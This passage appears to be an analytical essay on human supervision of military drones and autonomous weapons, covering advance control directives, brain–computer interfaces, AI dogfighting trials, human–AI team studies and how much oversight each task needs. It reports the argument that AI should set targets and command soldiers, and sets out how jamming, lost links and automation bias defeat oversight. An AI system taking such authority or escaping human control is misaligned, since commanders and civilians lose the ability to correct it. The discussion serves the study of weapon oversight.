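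How well a limit on target type works depends on the choice of type and the software's ability to recognise it. ICRC (2022) suggested confining autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and a tank is an easier case than a lorry, which either side might use. The Zaporizhzhia drone was technically limited to a location, set by its operator, and a type of object, set by its training. But the location was a petrol station, where civilians come and go all day, and the object was a propane tank. The limits also didn't account for the building in its way, and a drone that follows every rule about target selection can still kill the wrong people by crashing.

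The ICRC asks for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation, in addition to the limits. A weapon with no antenna cannot meet that demand. A drone with terminal guidance may be exempt on a technicality, because the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further human intervention after activation. If the pilot has clearly selected the target, the drone falls outside the definition, although nobody may be able to stop it for the last 18 seconds. That argument becomes weaker when the pilot marks the target less precisely.

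### Advance control directives

A few numerical limits cannot cover every situation a machine may meet while out of contact. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt bases meaningful human command on a fuller document, the advance control directive, in which a commander consents beforehand to what the machine may do. Devitt models it on advance care directives, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later cannot decide for themselves. The commander likewise decides while there is time to think, and the machine acts on those decisions later, when the fight is too fast or the link is cut.

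A commander, lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists would prepare a directive by first rehearsing the mission in simulation. They would slow down a cyberattack to examine each decision and speed up a long undersea patrol to keep people's attention from wandering. The directive would then record the machine's abilities and weaknesses, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which part of its behaviour. When out of contact, the machine would compare what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, take the actions authorised for them, and hand over a record when communication resumed.

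Devitt applies the medical conditions for valid consent, which require more than a signature. The commander must have the relevant facts, be able to reason about hypothetical events and probabilities, and decide without coercion or manipulation. The Patriot crews of 2003 would have failed this test because their training had left out the software's known errors.

Devitt concedes that the medical precedent is discouraging. Much evidence suggests that care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every combination of illnesses and treatments. Devitt replies that people can confine a machine to functions they can plan for, and that the machine will not revise the plan or depart from the authorised actions.

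Suppose a directive allows a drone to attack rocket launchers in a valley for one hour, because the village there is empty. Twenty minutes after the link fails, families return to the village. If the directive requires the drone to hold fire when civilians appear, and its camera can recognise them, the commander's consent still governs the drone's actions, because it specified when it would lapse. If the camera cannot distinguish a family from a launcher's crew, the directive contains the right rule but the drone cannot apply it. Devitt gives a similar example, in which a sensor identifies cardboard wheels as an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence.

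It is worse if nobody thought of returning families, because the drone then carries out a plan that its commander would have withdrawn at once. Devitt offers the drone's inability to depart from the plan as a reassurance, but here it makes the drone dangerous. When something unexpected happens, a doctor or relative at the bedside can interpret a patient's directive, but nobody can do this for a drone that is out of contact. Patients also accept risks to themselves, while a commander accepts them on behalf of people in the valley who never agreed to anything. The commander's signature can establish who made the decision, but it cannot make the attack acceptable to those people.

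Advance consent is therefore most convincing when it expires quickly and the machine holds fire in any situation its directive does not describe. It also suits places where little can change. Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship and software that counters cyberattacks. Devitt argues only that a state that considers an autonomous weapon justified should have to write down the justification and let others examine it, and does not recommend using directives to authorise any particular weapon.

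### Connecting the pilot's brain to the drone

Noticing and judging took up 8 of the 10 seconds in the airliner example, so some military researchers have considered speeding up the supervisor with a brain–computer interface. This device turns brain signals into computer code and can also send information back to the brain. Surgeons can implant it in the brain, or the user can wear it on the scalp, where the skull weakens the signals. Enemark considers what would happen if a fighter pilot used such a device to supervise several armed drones.

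Enemark accepts that a brain–computer interface might save lives. The brain typically reacts faster than the body moves, so a pilot might override an attack on a misidentified airliner sooner by thought than by pressing a button. Other writers argue that such interfaces could become the only way for people to keep up with machines. Enemark still rejects the interfaces, for two reasons.

The first concerns captured pilots. Soldiers normally stop being lawful targets once the enemy has captured and disarmed them, but captors can't take away an implant as they would a pistol. If the implant still connected the pilot to an armed drone nearby, the captors could reasonably regard the pilot as a continuing threat, and might kill the pilot or remove the implant by force. They might then treat every captured pilot the same way on suspicion.

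His second reason is that the device could weaken the pilot's moral agency. The drone's software would send information straight into the brain, so the pilot would have no screen to read and question. Enemark fears that the pilot would come to feel "at one" with the software, until overriding it no longer made sense. Automation bias would then be strongest in the pilot, who is supposed to resist it.

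Enemark's case is weakest on captured pilots. A captive could control a drone only through an implant, and only while a working drone was within range and the captors could not jam the signal. An implant small enough to fit in a skull would probably need the aircraft's radio to reach a drone many kilometres away, and a pilot who had ejected would no longer have that radio. The air force could also cancel the pilot's access as soon as the aircraft went down. Captors might not believe any of this and might still suspect the pilot after the real threat had ended, but that is a reason to design a device that visibly cannot work outside the cockpit rather than to rule out the technology.

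The argument about moral agency is more serious, but Enemark has no evidence that pilots would merge with the software in this way, and he acknowledges that the technology's future is speculative. The argument also depends on the device sending information into the brain. If the device only transmitted the pilot's "stop" command, the pilot would still read a screen and could still doubt what it showed.

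However, such a device would not save much time, which is a stronger objection than either of Enemark's. In the example, judging whether the aircraft is an airliner takes 5 seconds, while pressing a button takes a fraction of a second. An interface could shorten the judgement only by delivering the evidence faster or by doing part of the thinking, and doing part of the thinking brings back Enemark's worry about who is deciding. The order to stop would also still have to travel by radio from the fighter to the drone, and a jammer could block it.

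## Does the team fight better with a human in charge?

A supervisor with a working radio link and enough time to intervene may still not improve the team's results, because an intervention can spoil a mission as well as save it.

Supervisors add most when something happens that the software's designers did not foresee. A supervisor may know that friendly troops moved into a valley an hour ago, or may guess from the mattresses on the roofs that a column of lorries is carrying refugees. A supervisor can also keep the machine's attacks consistent with the commander's plan. For example, a supervisor can stop a drone from blowing up an enemy vehicle, though it is a valid target, on a bridge the commander needs intact for tomorrow's advance.

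The costs are delay, divided attention and bad overrides, in which the supervisor refuses a shot that the drone was right to propose.

Whether a veto does more good than harm depends on how often the software is wrong and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a supervisor catches 60 per cent of wrong proposals and blocks 5 per cent of sound ones. The veto helps if

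k × 0.60 × e > 0.05 × (1 − e)

where e is the share of proposals that are wrong and k is how many lost sound attacks are as bad as one wrong attack. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the supervisor helps only when more than about 1 proposal in 13 is wrong. If a wrong attack is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to about 1 in 1,200. The same person, with the same error rates, could therefore be a burden when approving a scout's route and well worth having when approving a strike. The formula leaves out delay and attention, which would raise both thresholds.

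### What a fair comparison would require

Researchers would need to run the same missions with people alone, machines alone and the two together. In the air, that means crewed fighters without drones, drones that nobody directs, and crewed fighters directing drones. All three forces should have the same sensors, weapons and safety rules, and cost about the same. Otherwise a fighter with three drones may do better than a lone fighter simply because it has four aircraft instead of one.

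The team should have to outperform both pilots without drones and drones without human direction. If it beats the pilots but loses to the drones, the drones are useful but the supervisor is making them less effective.

Some missions also need surprises, such as decoys, a change of orders halfway through, or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. A supervisor should help most in these situations, so putting one in every mission would exaggerate the supervisor's value. Researchers should report wins, losses, friendly fire and wrong targets separately, because a single score would not show when a team wins more often by shooting at more wrong targets.

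If the drones win 50 per cent of fights by themselves and 60 per cent with a supervisor, researchers would need roughly 390 fights of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No air force will fly that many live, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation, with live flights to check that the simulation is realistic.

### AI pilots against human pilots

The best-known result covers only two of the three forces. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, AI programs from eight companies flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). If the two had been equally good, the AI would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights.

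But the conditions favoured the AI. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*, the fights used only guns, and the AI did not have to follow the training rules that shape a pilot's habits, such as the ban on passing closer than 500 feet. The AI also had perfect information about the fight (The Next Web, 2020). Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, warned that "modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed". Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, lasted longer in each round while learning the AI's methods but never hit it, the magazine reported.

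The trial therefore measured who won a simulated gunfight. Javorsek hoped AI would eventually handle tasks like dogfighting while the pilot supervised several aircraft as a "battle manager", but nobody in the trial did that job.

DARPA and the Air Force next put AI into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first real dogfights between an AI-flown F-16 and one with a human pilot. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

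Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI programs, and they never had to take over. This is good evidence that the AI could fly close to another jet without an accident. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the programme's manager would not disclose who won, so the flights are weak evidence about fighting. The article also reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in computer simulations before the flights, but engineers had not yet told it to avoid overloading the airframe, which is another reason to insist on equal rules.

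According to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, AI was routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range by September 2026, and the next step was combat beyond visual range. In a dogfight, both sides can see the enemy, and the AI's quick reactions count for a lot. At long range, a pilot has to work out from incomplete sensor data what is out there, whether it is hostile and whether it is a decoy. A supervisor might be most useful for these judgements. DARPA's *AIR*, which describes the research programme for long-range combat, lists deception, uncertain knowledge and larger engagements among the problems that earlier research avoided.

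In the summer of 2026, the programme first flew an ordinary F-16 under AI control, using an added autonomy kit. A test pilot took off, handed control to the AI and took it back to land, according to Aerospace America. A cockpit switch transfers control, which DARPA (2026) describes as a safe way to experiment with a human on the loop. So far, the flight shows that the equipment works. The AI pilots will start with dogfights, move on to one-against-one fights at growing distances, and finish with four against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master.

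These later flights could be far more informative than the X-62A's. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme at the time, told Aerospace America that the X-62A's AI had "perfect" information and engaged simulations instead of using live sensors. The new test aircraft give the AI the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet and the same gaps in information as a human pilot. DARPA could therefore compare human and AI formations on nearly equal terms, but it would still have to add formations in which a person directs the AI aircraft.

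### Fighters directing drones

In late 2026 the Air Force began trying that third arrangement. Crewed fighters first flew beside the new collaborative combat aircraft in the summer but did not control them, D'Urso notes. The F-22 pilot who directed a YFQ-44A in October was therefore the first to link a crewed fighter to one of these drones. The flight showed that the link works, but did not test whether the pilot or the drone would have done better or worse without the other.

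A month later, drones running Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and used tactics for fighting aircraft beyond visual range, which Stassis (2026) reported as a first in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. This was also a demonstration, and an aircraft can carry out a tactic correctly but still lose to an enemy who expects it.

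The first large test is Emerald Flag, an exercise that links many aircraft and command networks, but there are no results yet. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 3 December 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, operations director of the unit preparing the drones for service, said in September that they would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. It would be the first live run of such a mission from start to finish.

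Bartlett said the first exercise would be small and expected to learn from it whether the radio works, whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works, and whether pilots come to trust the drones. These are sensible first aims, but pilots can come to trust a drone that makes them less effective. To measure what supervision adds, the Air Force would have to fly the same attack several times and change only how much the pilots direct the drones.

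### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine has used ground robots in combat, though most accounts of their successes come from the units that used them. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade reported that it had taken a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region and captured soldiers there without sending infantry into the assault. Flying drones and a ground robot loaded with explosives struck the position. As a second robot approached, the surviving Russians held up a cardboard sign to say they wanted to surrender, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines.

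This is a small but clear example of what a supervisor can add. The robots' operators, watching by video, understood the sign and did not set off the second charge. A robot that only recognised bunkers would have had no reason to stop. The example is weaker evidence about whether robots attack better than infantry, because a brigade is more likely to publicise a successful assault than several failed ones.

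Robots have also replaced people in some of the most dangerous support work. Ukraine's 1st Separate Medical Battalion reported in November 2025 that an armoured robot had brought back a wounded soldier who had been stranded for 33 days. The trip took almost six hours, and the robot finished it with a wheel damaged by a mine. Earlier attempts to reach the soldier had failed, and a fair success rate would have to include them. A fair count of lives saved would also have to include the ambulance crews who did not have to make the trip.

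The robots reduce soldiers' exposure to danger, but they still need people. A robot driven by radio needs a driver for the whole trip, often a second person flying a drone overhead to see the road, and others to repair and load it. If four people keep one supply robot running, the unit still needs all four, though they are now out of the line of fire. That may be an excellent trade, but the unit cannot add robots without people to run them. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reports that the US Army was learning a similar lesson, that units can handle only so many uncrewed systems, amid a push to hand out more small drones.

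### What civilian experiments found

Civilian researchers have run many experiments comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pools 106 of them. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the number of standard deviations between two averages. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

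| Comparison | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |

Teams of people and AI did much better than unaided people, but on average worse than the better partner alone. The gain in creative tasks was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent, so adding people to the AI lowered accuracy. In another, on classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent, AI 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent.

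It is hard for a pilot to improve on software that is more accurate than they are. Suppose a pilot correctly identifies 80 per cent of aircraft as friend or foe, software identifies 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. At least one of them is right about 98 per cent of the aircraft, so that is the most the team could score. They disagree about 26 per cent of the aircraft, and the software is right in 69 per cent of those disagreements. The pilot therefore improves on the software only by picking the right answer in more than 69 per cent of them, and a pilot who cannot tell when the software is likely to be wrong should accept the software's answer.

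A later study with a stronger AI had a similar result. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written medical cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those with ordinary references scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with ordinary references.

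These results apply best to a supervisor who reviews one contact at a time and accepts or rejects the software's label. If the software is clearly better than the pilot at recognising aircraft, the pilot's second opinion will probably lower the team's accuracy, and a pilot who is tired and under fire may lower it further.

These results carry over less well to the rest of the supervisor's work. Nobody in the hotel experiment was trying to fool the AI in particular, while an enemy will study a drone's software, then paint, heat or move decoys to deceive it. Software that scores 90 per cent in testing may do much worse in combat, and a person with other information may notice. The experiments also mostly scored every mistake equally, though one mistake may waste a missile and another may kill a busload of people. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned different parts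 of the task to the person and the AI in advance, which is how the Air Force wants pilots and drones to work.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

If people often worsen the performance of a machine that outperforms them, it may be a mistake to assume that they should lead the team. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, argued that they should. He calls such teams centaurs, in which machines contribute speed, precision and the ability to process a lot of data, and people contribute flexibility and moral judgement. He takes as his model the C-RAM gun, which can shoot down rockets by itself but waits for a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly aircraft.

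*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) predicts that many teams will look more like a minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. AI would set the goals and choose the targets, and people would carry out its decisions.

Computers became good at chess and logistics long before robots could reliably walk through mud or pick up an unfamiliar object, and Sparrow and Henschke conclude that "AI heads are still better than robot bodies". In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides what to ship and directs workers to it, and they fetch it because human hands are still better at grasping things. On a battlefield, they argue, people would likewise still have to load guns, clear buildings and service a ship's engines, while software combined reports from drones and satellites and decided what to shoot.

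Scharre doubts that machines can handle the moral side of choosing targets. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the choice easier. In some engagements every submarine or tank in the area may be a legitimate target, so software only has to recognise a submarine or tank.

They then argue that soldiers will come to treat the advice on their headsets as orders, whatever the regulations call it. Soldiers tend to trust a reliable machine, and a soldier who ignores software with a wider view of the battle may get comrades killed. As battles speed up, forces that let AI decide would beat forces that wait for people, so commanders who want to win and to protect their troops would have both military and moral reasons to adopt minotaurs.

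The claim about machine thinking looks stronger than it did in 2023, now that AI pilots routinely dogfight. But the comparison between human and robot bodies does not apply everywhere. Sparrow and Henschke concede that machines already move well in the air, where they have no mud to cross and nothing to pick up. If AI becomes the better fighter pilot, an air force will have little need for humans to carry out the AI's decisions and could send the drones alone.

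Ukraine's ground robots have so far often worked the other way around, with people in cover doing the thinking and machines carrying ammunition through the mud. This works because a remotely driven robot only has to move, not interpret its surroundings. But one army can use both arrangements. Sparrow and Henschke cite reports that Ukrainian software was already helping to assign targets to artillery, whose crews still do the lifting and loading.

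Sparrow and Henschke's argument is weakest on friendly fire, which they expect AI command to reduce. They count a team as a minotaur if the person in the loop is unlikely to contradict the machine. By that definition, the Patriot crew who deferred to their software and shot down the Tornado in 2003 were part of a minotaur. Better software will make fewer such mistakes, but people's deference to a machine shows only that they trust it, which is not enough reason to put it in charge.

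The claim that minotaurs will win also needs evidence that the air trials have not yet produced. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge a similar problem with AI generals, which they think will not be feasible until simulations represent weapons, terrain and people accurately. The problem also affects smaller decisions, since an AI that learned to assign targets in a simulation without refugees will not have learned what to do when refugees are present.

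Many people first object on moral grounds that a machine should not be able to send a person to die. Sparrow and Henschke acknowledge that a machine cannot respect soldiers as people with purposes of their own, or give and answer reasons. But they point out that human officers also order soldiers into danger for purposes the soldiers did not choose. This reply is only partly convincing. A lieutenant who thinks an order is senseless can demand an explanation from an officer who understands what is being asked of the platoon and may have to face the families afterwards. Human orders are not always better, but soldiers commanded by a machine would lose this protection.

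Sparrow and Henschke say the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is exaggerated. A squad that takes directions from AI is a minotaur, but if a human captain sets the AI's goals, the company as a whole looks like a centaur. So the practical question is which decisions the captain keeps.

### The case for complementary abilities

Feldman and colleagues, whose example of a weapon that loses its handler was the war elephant, propose that people keep a different set of decisions, combining human and machine abilities instead of substituting one for the other. Teams of human "AI Operators" and AI "Proxy Operators" would manage autonomous weapons that fight at machine speed. The people would watch for patterns in the weapons' behavior across the battlefield and judge whether they are still working properly, much as an elephant's handler let the animal fight and watched it for signs of panic.

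This avoids some of the trouble in the civilian experiments, because the operator does not second-guess each identification. If software identifies 98 of 100 vehicles correctly, a person who reviews all 100 will probably overturn some correct identifications. The operator can instead look for patterns that none of the drones could see from its own camera, such as the last five drones all attacking vehicles beside the same hospital.

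Feldman and colleagues expect such systems to be more ethical than purely autonomous ones and to cope with a wider range of conditions. They support this with historical and modern examples but no trial comparing the two. Operators would also need to see several attacks before they could notice a pattern, so the arrangement suits decoys and jammers, whose early mistakes do little harm, better than missiles. If the proxies learned from the same data as the weapons, they might not flag the attacks near the hospital.

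## How much supervision does each task need?

A pilot may need to approve every missile a drone fires but only be told when it changes route, and may never need to think about how it keeps its wings level. A single level of supervision for the whole drone would be too little for the missiles or too much for the flying. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, similarly advised NATO to use high automation for rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails, and less for command decisions in changing situations, because designers fix the software's rules early and cannot foresee everything. But even one task, such as attacking a missile launcher, combines several kinds of work that may each need a different amount of supervision.

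### A setting for each stage

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers choose a level of automation for each stage separately. For decisions and actions, the levels run from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

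A missile-carrying drone could search with its own radar, label a vehicle as a launcher and fly the attack by itself, while the decision to attack stayed at level 5. Raising only that decision to level 6 would move the pilot from in the loop to on the loop. The pilot can also lose influence even if the decision stays at level 5. If software does all the analysis and shows only its conclusion, the pilot still approves every shot but has little information with which to judge it.

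To choose a level of automation, designers first consider how it would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation and complacency, and which skills they might lose. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be. For weapons, it would be better to consider the consequences first, because a comfortable workload doesn't justify letting a drone choose its own targets. Slides from NASA state that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works but also causes greater problems when it fails, though transparency can reduce those problems.

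### What the person must see, expect and change

A level of automation specifies how much the machine does, but not what the person needs in order to supervise it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed interdependence analysis for this purpose. They think designers too often divide a job between people and machines and then neglect how each part depends on the others. Their method examines three properties of the team:

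- **Observability:** members can see what they need to know about one another's status, task and surroundings.
- **Predictability:** members act regularly enough for others to plan around them.
- **Directability:** members can influence one another through orders, advice or warnings.

The pilot who had one icon and two seconds could direct the drone by refusing the shot, but could not observe the evidence for it. When an enemy jams the link, the pilot can neither observe nor direct the drone and can only predict what it will do, which is why a machine that works out of contact needs such tight limits.

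Designers begin the analysis by listing the steps of a mission and the knowledge, skills and resources each step requires. They then choose a main performer for each step, list the team members who might help, and assign a colour to each performer and potential helper.

| Colour | Main performer | Possible helper |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with perfect reliability | Could make it more reliable |
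| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A scout drone that sometimes mistakes lorries for launchers would be rated yellow. If the pilot can check its pictures, the pilot is also yellow, and supervision is useful here. Otherwise the pilot is red, and nobody can correct the drone's mistakes.

The designers then work out who must observe, predict or direct what, and repeat the analysis because each solution creates new needs. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person with a guide dog can get around but now needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, a pilot who checks a scout's labels needs pictures, bandwidth to receive them and time to look at them. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

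### A strike and reconnaissance mission

*USMC Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (Drake, Gatlin and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to a future US Marine Corps mission. Five US Army majors wrote it while they were master's students at the Naval Postgraduate School. In their scenario, a crewed aircraft launches an unarmed drone to search an area for targets, with support from a ground control station. They divided the mission into 17 tasks and 33 subtasks, which required 85 capacities. They then rated the team twice, once with the drone as main performer and once with the crewed aircraft.

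The resulting requirements give the drone much more freedom in some tasks than in others. It controls its own sensors while searching, though the crew must be able to redirect them. It must keep track of what the crew is doing, so that it reports a dangerous target immediately but waits to report a minor one while the pilots are busy. If it is attacked, it reacts by itself, following doctrine and drills rehearsed with the crew.

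The crew supervises reports and attacks more closely. They must be able to correct the drone's report before sending it up the chain of command, for example if it lists two unknown trucks that the pilots recognise as friendly civilian vehicles. The drone may recommend a weapon, but the crew makes the final decision to fire. Drake and colleagues also require the Marine Corps to write a policy on autonomous lethal decisions before using such a drone.

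Two of their recommendations conflict. They suggest that the drone save bandwidth by processing its images on board and sending a short message or a thumbnail. But the pilots can correct the report about the trucks only if they can see the trucks well enough to recognise them. The drone could instead send short messages for most contacts and a full image for any that might lead to an attack.

The study shows that interdependence analysis can produce specific requirements, but not that following them improves a team's performance. The students assumed that the drone could already identify targets, although how much checking it needs depends largely on how reliably it does this. They designed an experiment but left it for later researchers to run. It would compare ten two-person crews who fully control a drone with ten who work with an autonomous one, but groups that small would reveal only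 a very large difference.

### What raises or lowers the need

How much supervision a task needs depends mostly on how bad a mistake would be and whether anyone could undo it. A scout that takes a wrong turn wastes fuel but can turn back, while a missile that hits the wrong vehicle kills people. Some harms only seem reversible. A jammer can stop transmitting at any moment, but that doesn't help a patient whose ambulance came too late because the jammer blocked the call.

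A mistake does more harm when civilians are nearby. Their movements can also make a decision made in advance out of date, as happened when the families returned to the valley.

A reliable machine needs less supervision, but only in conditions like those in which engineers tested it. Even an excellent test result leaves some doubt. If a drone sorts 300 vehicles into launchers and lorries without a mistake, its true error rate could still be 1 in 100, because a drone with that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. A test run in summer also provides little evidence of how well the drone would identify launchers under snow.

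When time is short, human judgement is still needed, but people must exercise it earlier. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on AI-enabled weapons, warns that armed forces may instead come to see the person as a bottleneck as combat speeds up, and argues that the pressure to reduce human input would make existing ethical and legal problems worse. A force that skips human approval because it takes too long should therefore have to show who made the judgement beforehand, and on what evidence.

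A step needs less supervision if a human will later check its result using different information. An occasional mistake by an unmanned scout is acceptable if the pilot will examine the vehicle through another camera before firing.

### One fighter, four drones

Suppose a fighter pilot leads four drones against a mobile missile launcher in empty hills. One drone scouts for the launcher, one jams its radar, one acts as a decoy, and one carries missiles. Trevithick reports three to eight drones per fighter, so four is near the low end. The radio link works, and the pilot has several minutes to decide on the attack.

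*GURU* (2026), which describes a system for automating engineering and operations, recommends that people who supervise many aircraft stop piloting them continuously and instead set intent and constraints, handle exceptions and authorise actions. The table divides the four-drone mission similarly.

| Drone | Decide beforehand | Approve at the time | Only hear about | Be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
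| Scout | Search area and what to look for | Nothing | Contacts and major detours | The search |
| Jammer | Frequencies, direction, power and end time | Nothing within those limits | When jamming starts and ends | All jamming |
| Decoy | Route, and where missiles fired at it might land | Nothing | Enemy fire | The flight |
| Missile carrier | Target type, area, safe distances and time limit | Each launch, after seeing the launcher | Position, fuel and missiles left | The launch and, if possible, the missile in flight |

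The three right-hand columns correspond roughly to levels 5, 7 and 6 of the automation scale. The scale has no level for decisions made beforehand, although this mission relies mostly on them. Planners on the ground can make many of these decisions, which saves the pilot's attention. According to *The Missing Pieces of NATO's Autonomous Collaborative Platform Strategy* (Anderson, 2025), NATO's rules of engagement already contain measurable limits that software could apply, including safe zones, lists of sensitive targets, safe-distance charts and estimates of collateral damage.

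The pilot has to approve only the launch, because it is the one action here that could immediately kill the wrong people. The scout's mistakes matter less as long as the pilot looks at the launcher before firing. The jammer and the decoy can work by themselves because the hills are empty and someone has already set limits on what both systems can do.

Now the scout finds three buses full of people 200 metres from the launcher. Everything else stays the same.

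| Drone | Decide beforehand | Approve at the time | Only hear about | Be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | As before, plus an order to report civilians immediately | Turning its camera away from the buses | Movements of the buses | The search |
| Jammer | As before, plus a rule to pause if civilians appear | Any jamming that could block the passengers' phones | When jamming starts and ends | All jamming |
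| Decoy | As before, plus a holding area away from people | Any flight that could draw missiles over the buses | Enemy fire | The flight |
| Missile carrier | As before, plus a rule that civilians cancel any earlier permission, and an empty place to divert a missile | Each launch, after seeing both the launcher and the buses | Position, fuel and missiles left | The launch and, if possible, the missile in flight |

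Each of the four drones now has an action that needs approval. If each approval takes 15 seconds, all four take a minute, during which the pilot also has to fly the fighter and decide whether to attack at all. The pilot can therefore supervise fewer drones just when supervision matters most. A force that plans for four drones in empty hills should also plan which drones to send away when civilians appear. Here, the decoy could go to its holding area, and the jammer could stay silent until the pilot had decided about the launcher.

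An incoming missile changes the original table in the opposite direction, toward less supervision. Suppose a missile is heading for the fighter at 1,000 metres a second from 20 kilometres away, and the missile carrier can shoot it down. The pilot has 20 seconds. If approval takes 10 seconds, as in the earlier airliner example, the missile will have covered half the distance before the carrier fires, leaving less time for a second shot if the first misses. The jammer and the decoy should therefore respond immediately, and the missile carrier should fire unless the pilot stops it.

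The decision to allow this has to come before the flight, with narrower limits than for the attack on the launcher. The drone might fire without approval only at an object heading for the formation faster than any crewed aircraft can fly. That rule would have protected the Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003. The interceptor's seeker should also reject slower targets, because it may find a real aircraft by itself, as Hawley believes happened near Karbala.

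### When a support task decides the attack

Anderson notes that most people who write about these aircraft would let the machine make non-lethal decisions and have a person authorise attacks. But a support task can determine whom the force attacks. In Anderson's example, a reconnaissance drone finds a target and notifies a fighter pilot, who sends another drone to attack it. If the pilot sees only the word "launcher" on a map, the reconnaissance drone's software has in effect chosen the target, even though that drone is unarmed and a person ordered the attack.

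The supervision a task needs should depend on its consequences, not on what the task is called. Almost every task can affect who gets harmed, since even a weather forecast can affect whom a missile hits. A narrower test is whether a mistake in the task could change who suffers serious harm without anyone having a real chance to notice first. A wrong forecast usually could not, because the pilot can look out of the window, but a wrong label on a lorry could if the pilot never sees the lorry.

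The scout's errors can matter even when they are rare. Suppose it wrongly labels 2 lorries in 100 as launchers and finds every real launcher. In an area with 50 lorries and one launcher, it will on average report one false launcher along with the real one, so about half of its launcher reports will be wrong. The pilot only needs to check the two or so vehicles that the scout calls launchers, preferably with a different sensor, before anyone orders an attack. The other labels can stay in the column of things the pilot is only told about, unless a missed launcher would put other aircraft at risk.

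In 2006, Draper and colleagues also argued for human review because computers could not understand what reconnaissance information meant. That argument has weakened as AI has improved. They also pointed out that the information itself is incomplete and uncertain, which is still true however well software interprets it. For example, software may correctly identify a lorry in a picture, but it cannot determine from the picture alone that the owner uses it to deliver bread.

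Jamming is harder to supervise, because the pilot may never see the harm. Suppose the jammer is 5 kilometres from an enemy radar and 50 kilometres from a town, and it transmits equally in all directions. Its signal is 100 times weaker in the town than at the radar, but satellite navigation signals are so faint that it could still drown them out if it covers their frequencies. Ambulances might lose their way, but nothing on the pilot's screen would show it, so the pilot would have no reason to stop the jamming, despite being able to.

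In interdependence analysis terms, the pilot can direct the jammer but cannot observe its effects, so asking the pilot for approval every few minutes would add work without much protection. It would be better to exclude emergency frequencies before the flight, aim the signal away from the town, and have the jamming stop after a set time unless someone renews it. Someone on the ground could listen for disrupted services and have the authority to end the jamming. These precautions will not always be enough. If the enemy radar shares a frequency with a civilian service, a commander has to decide whether protecting the aircraft is worth disrupting that service.

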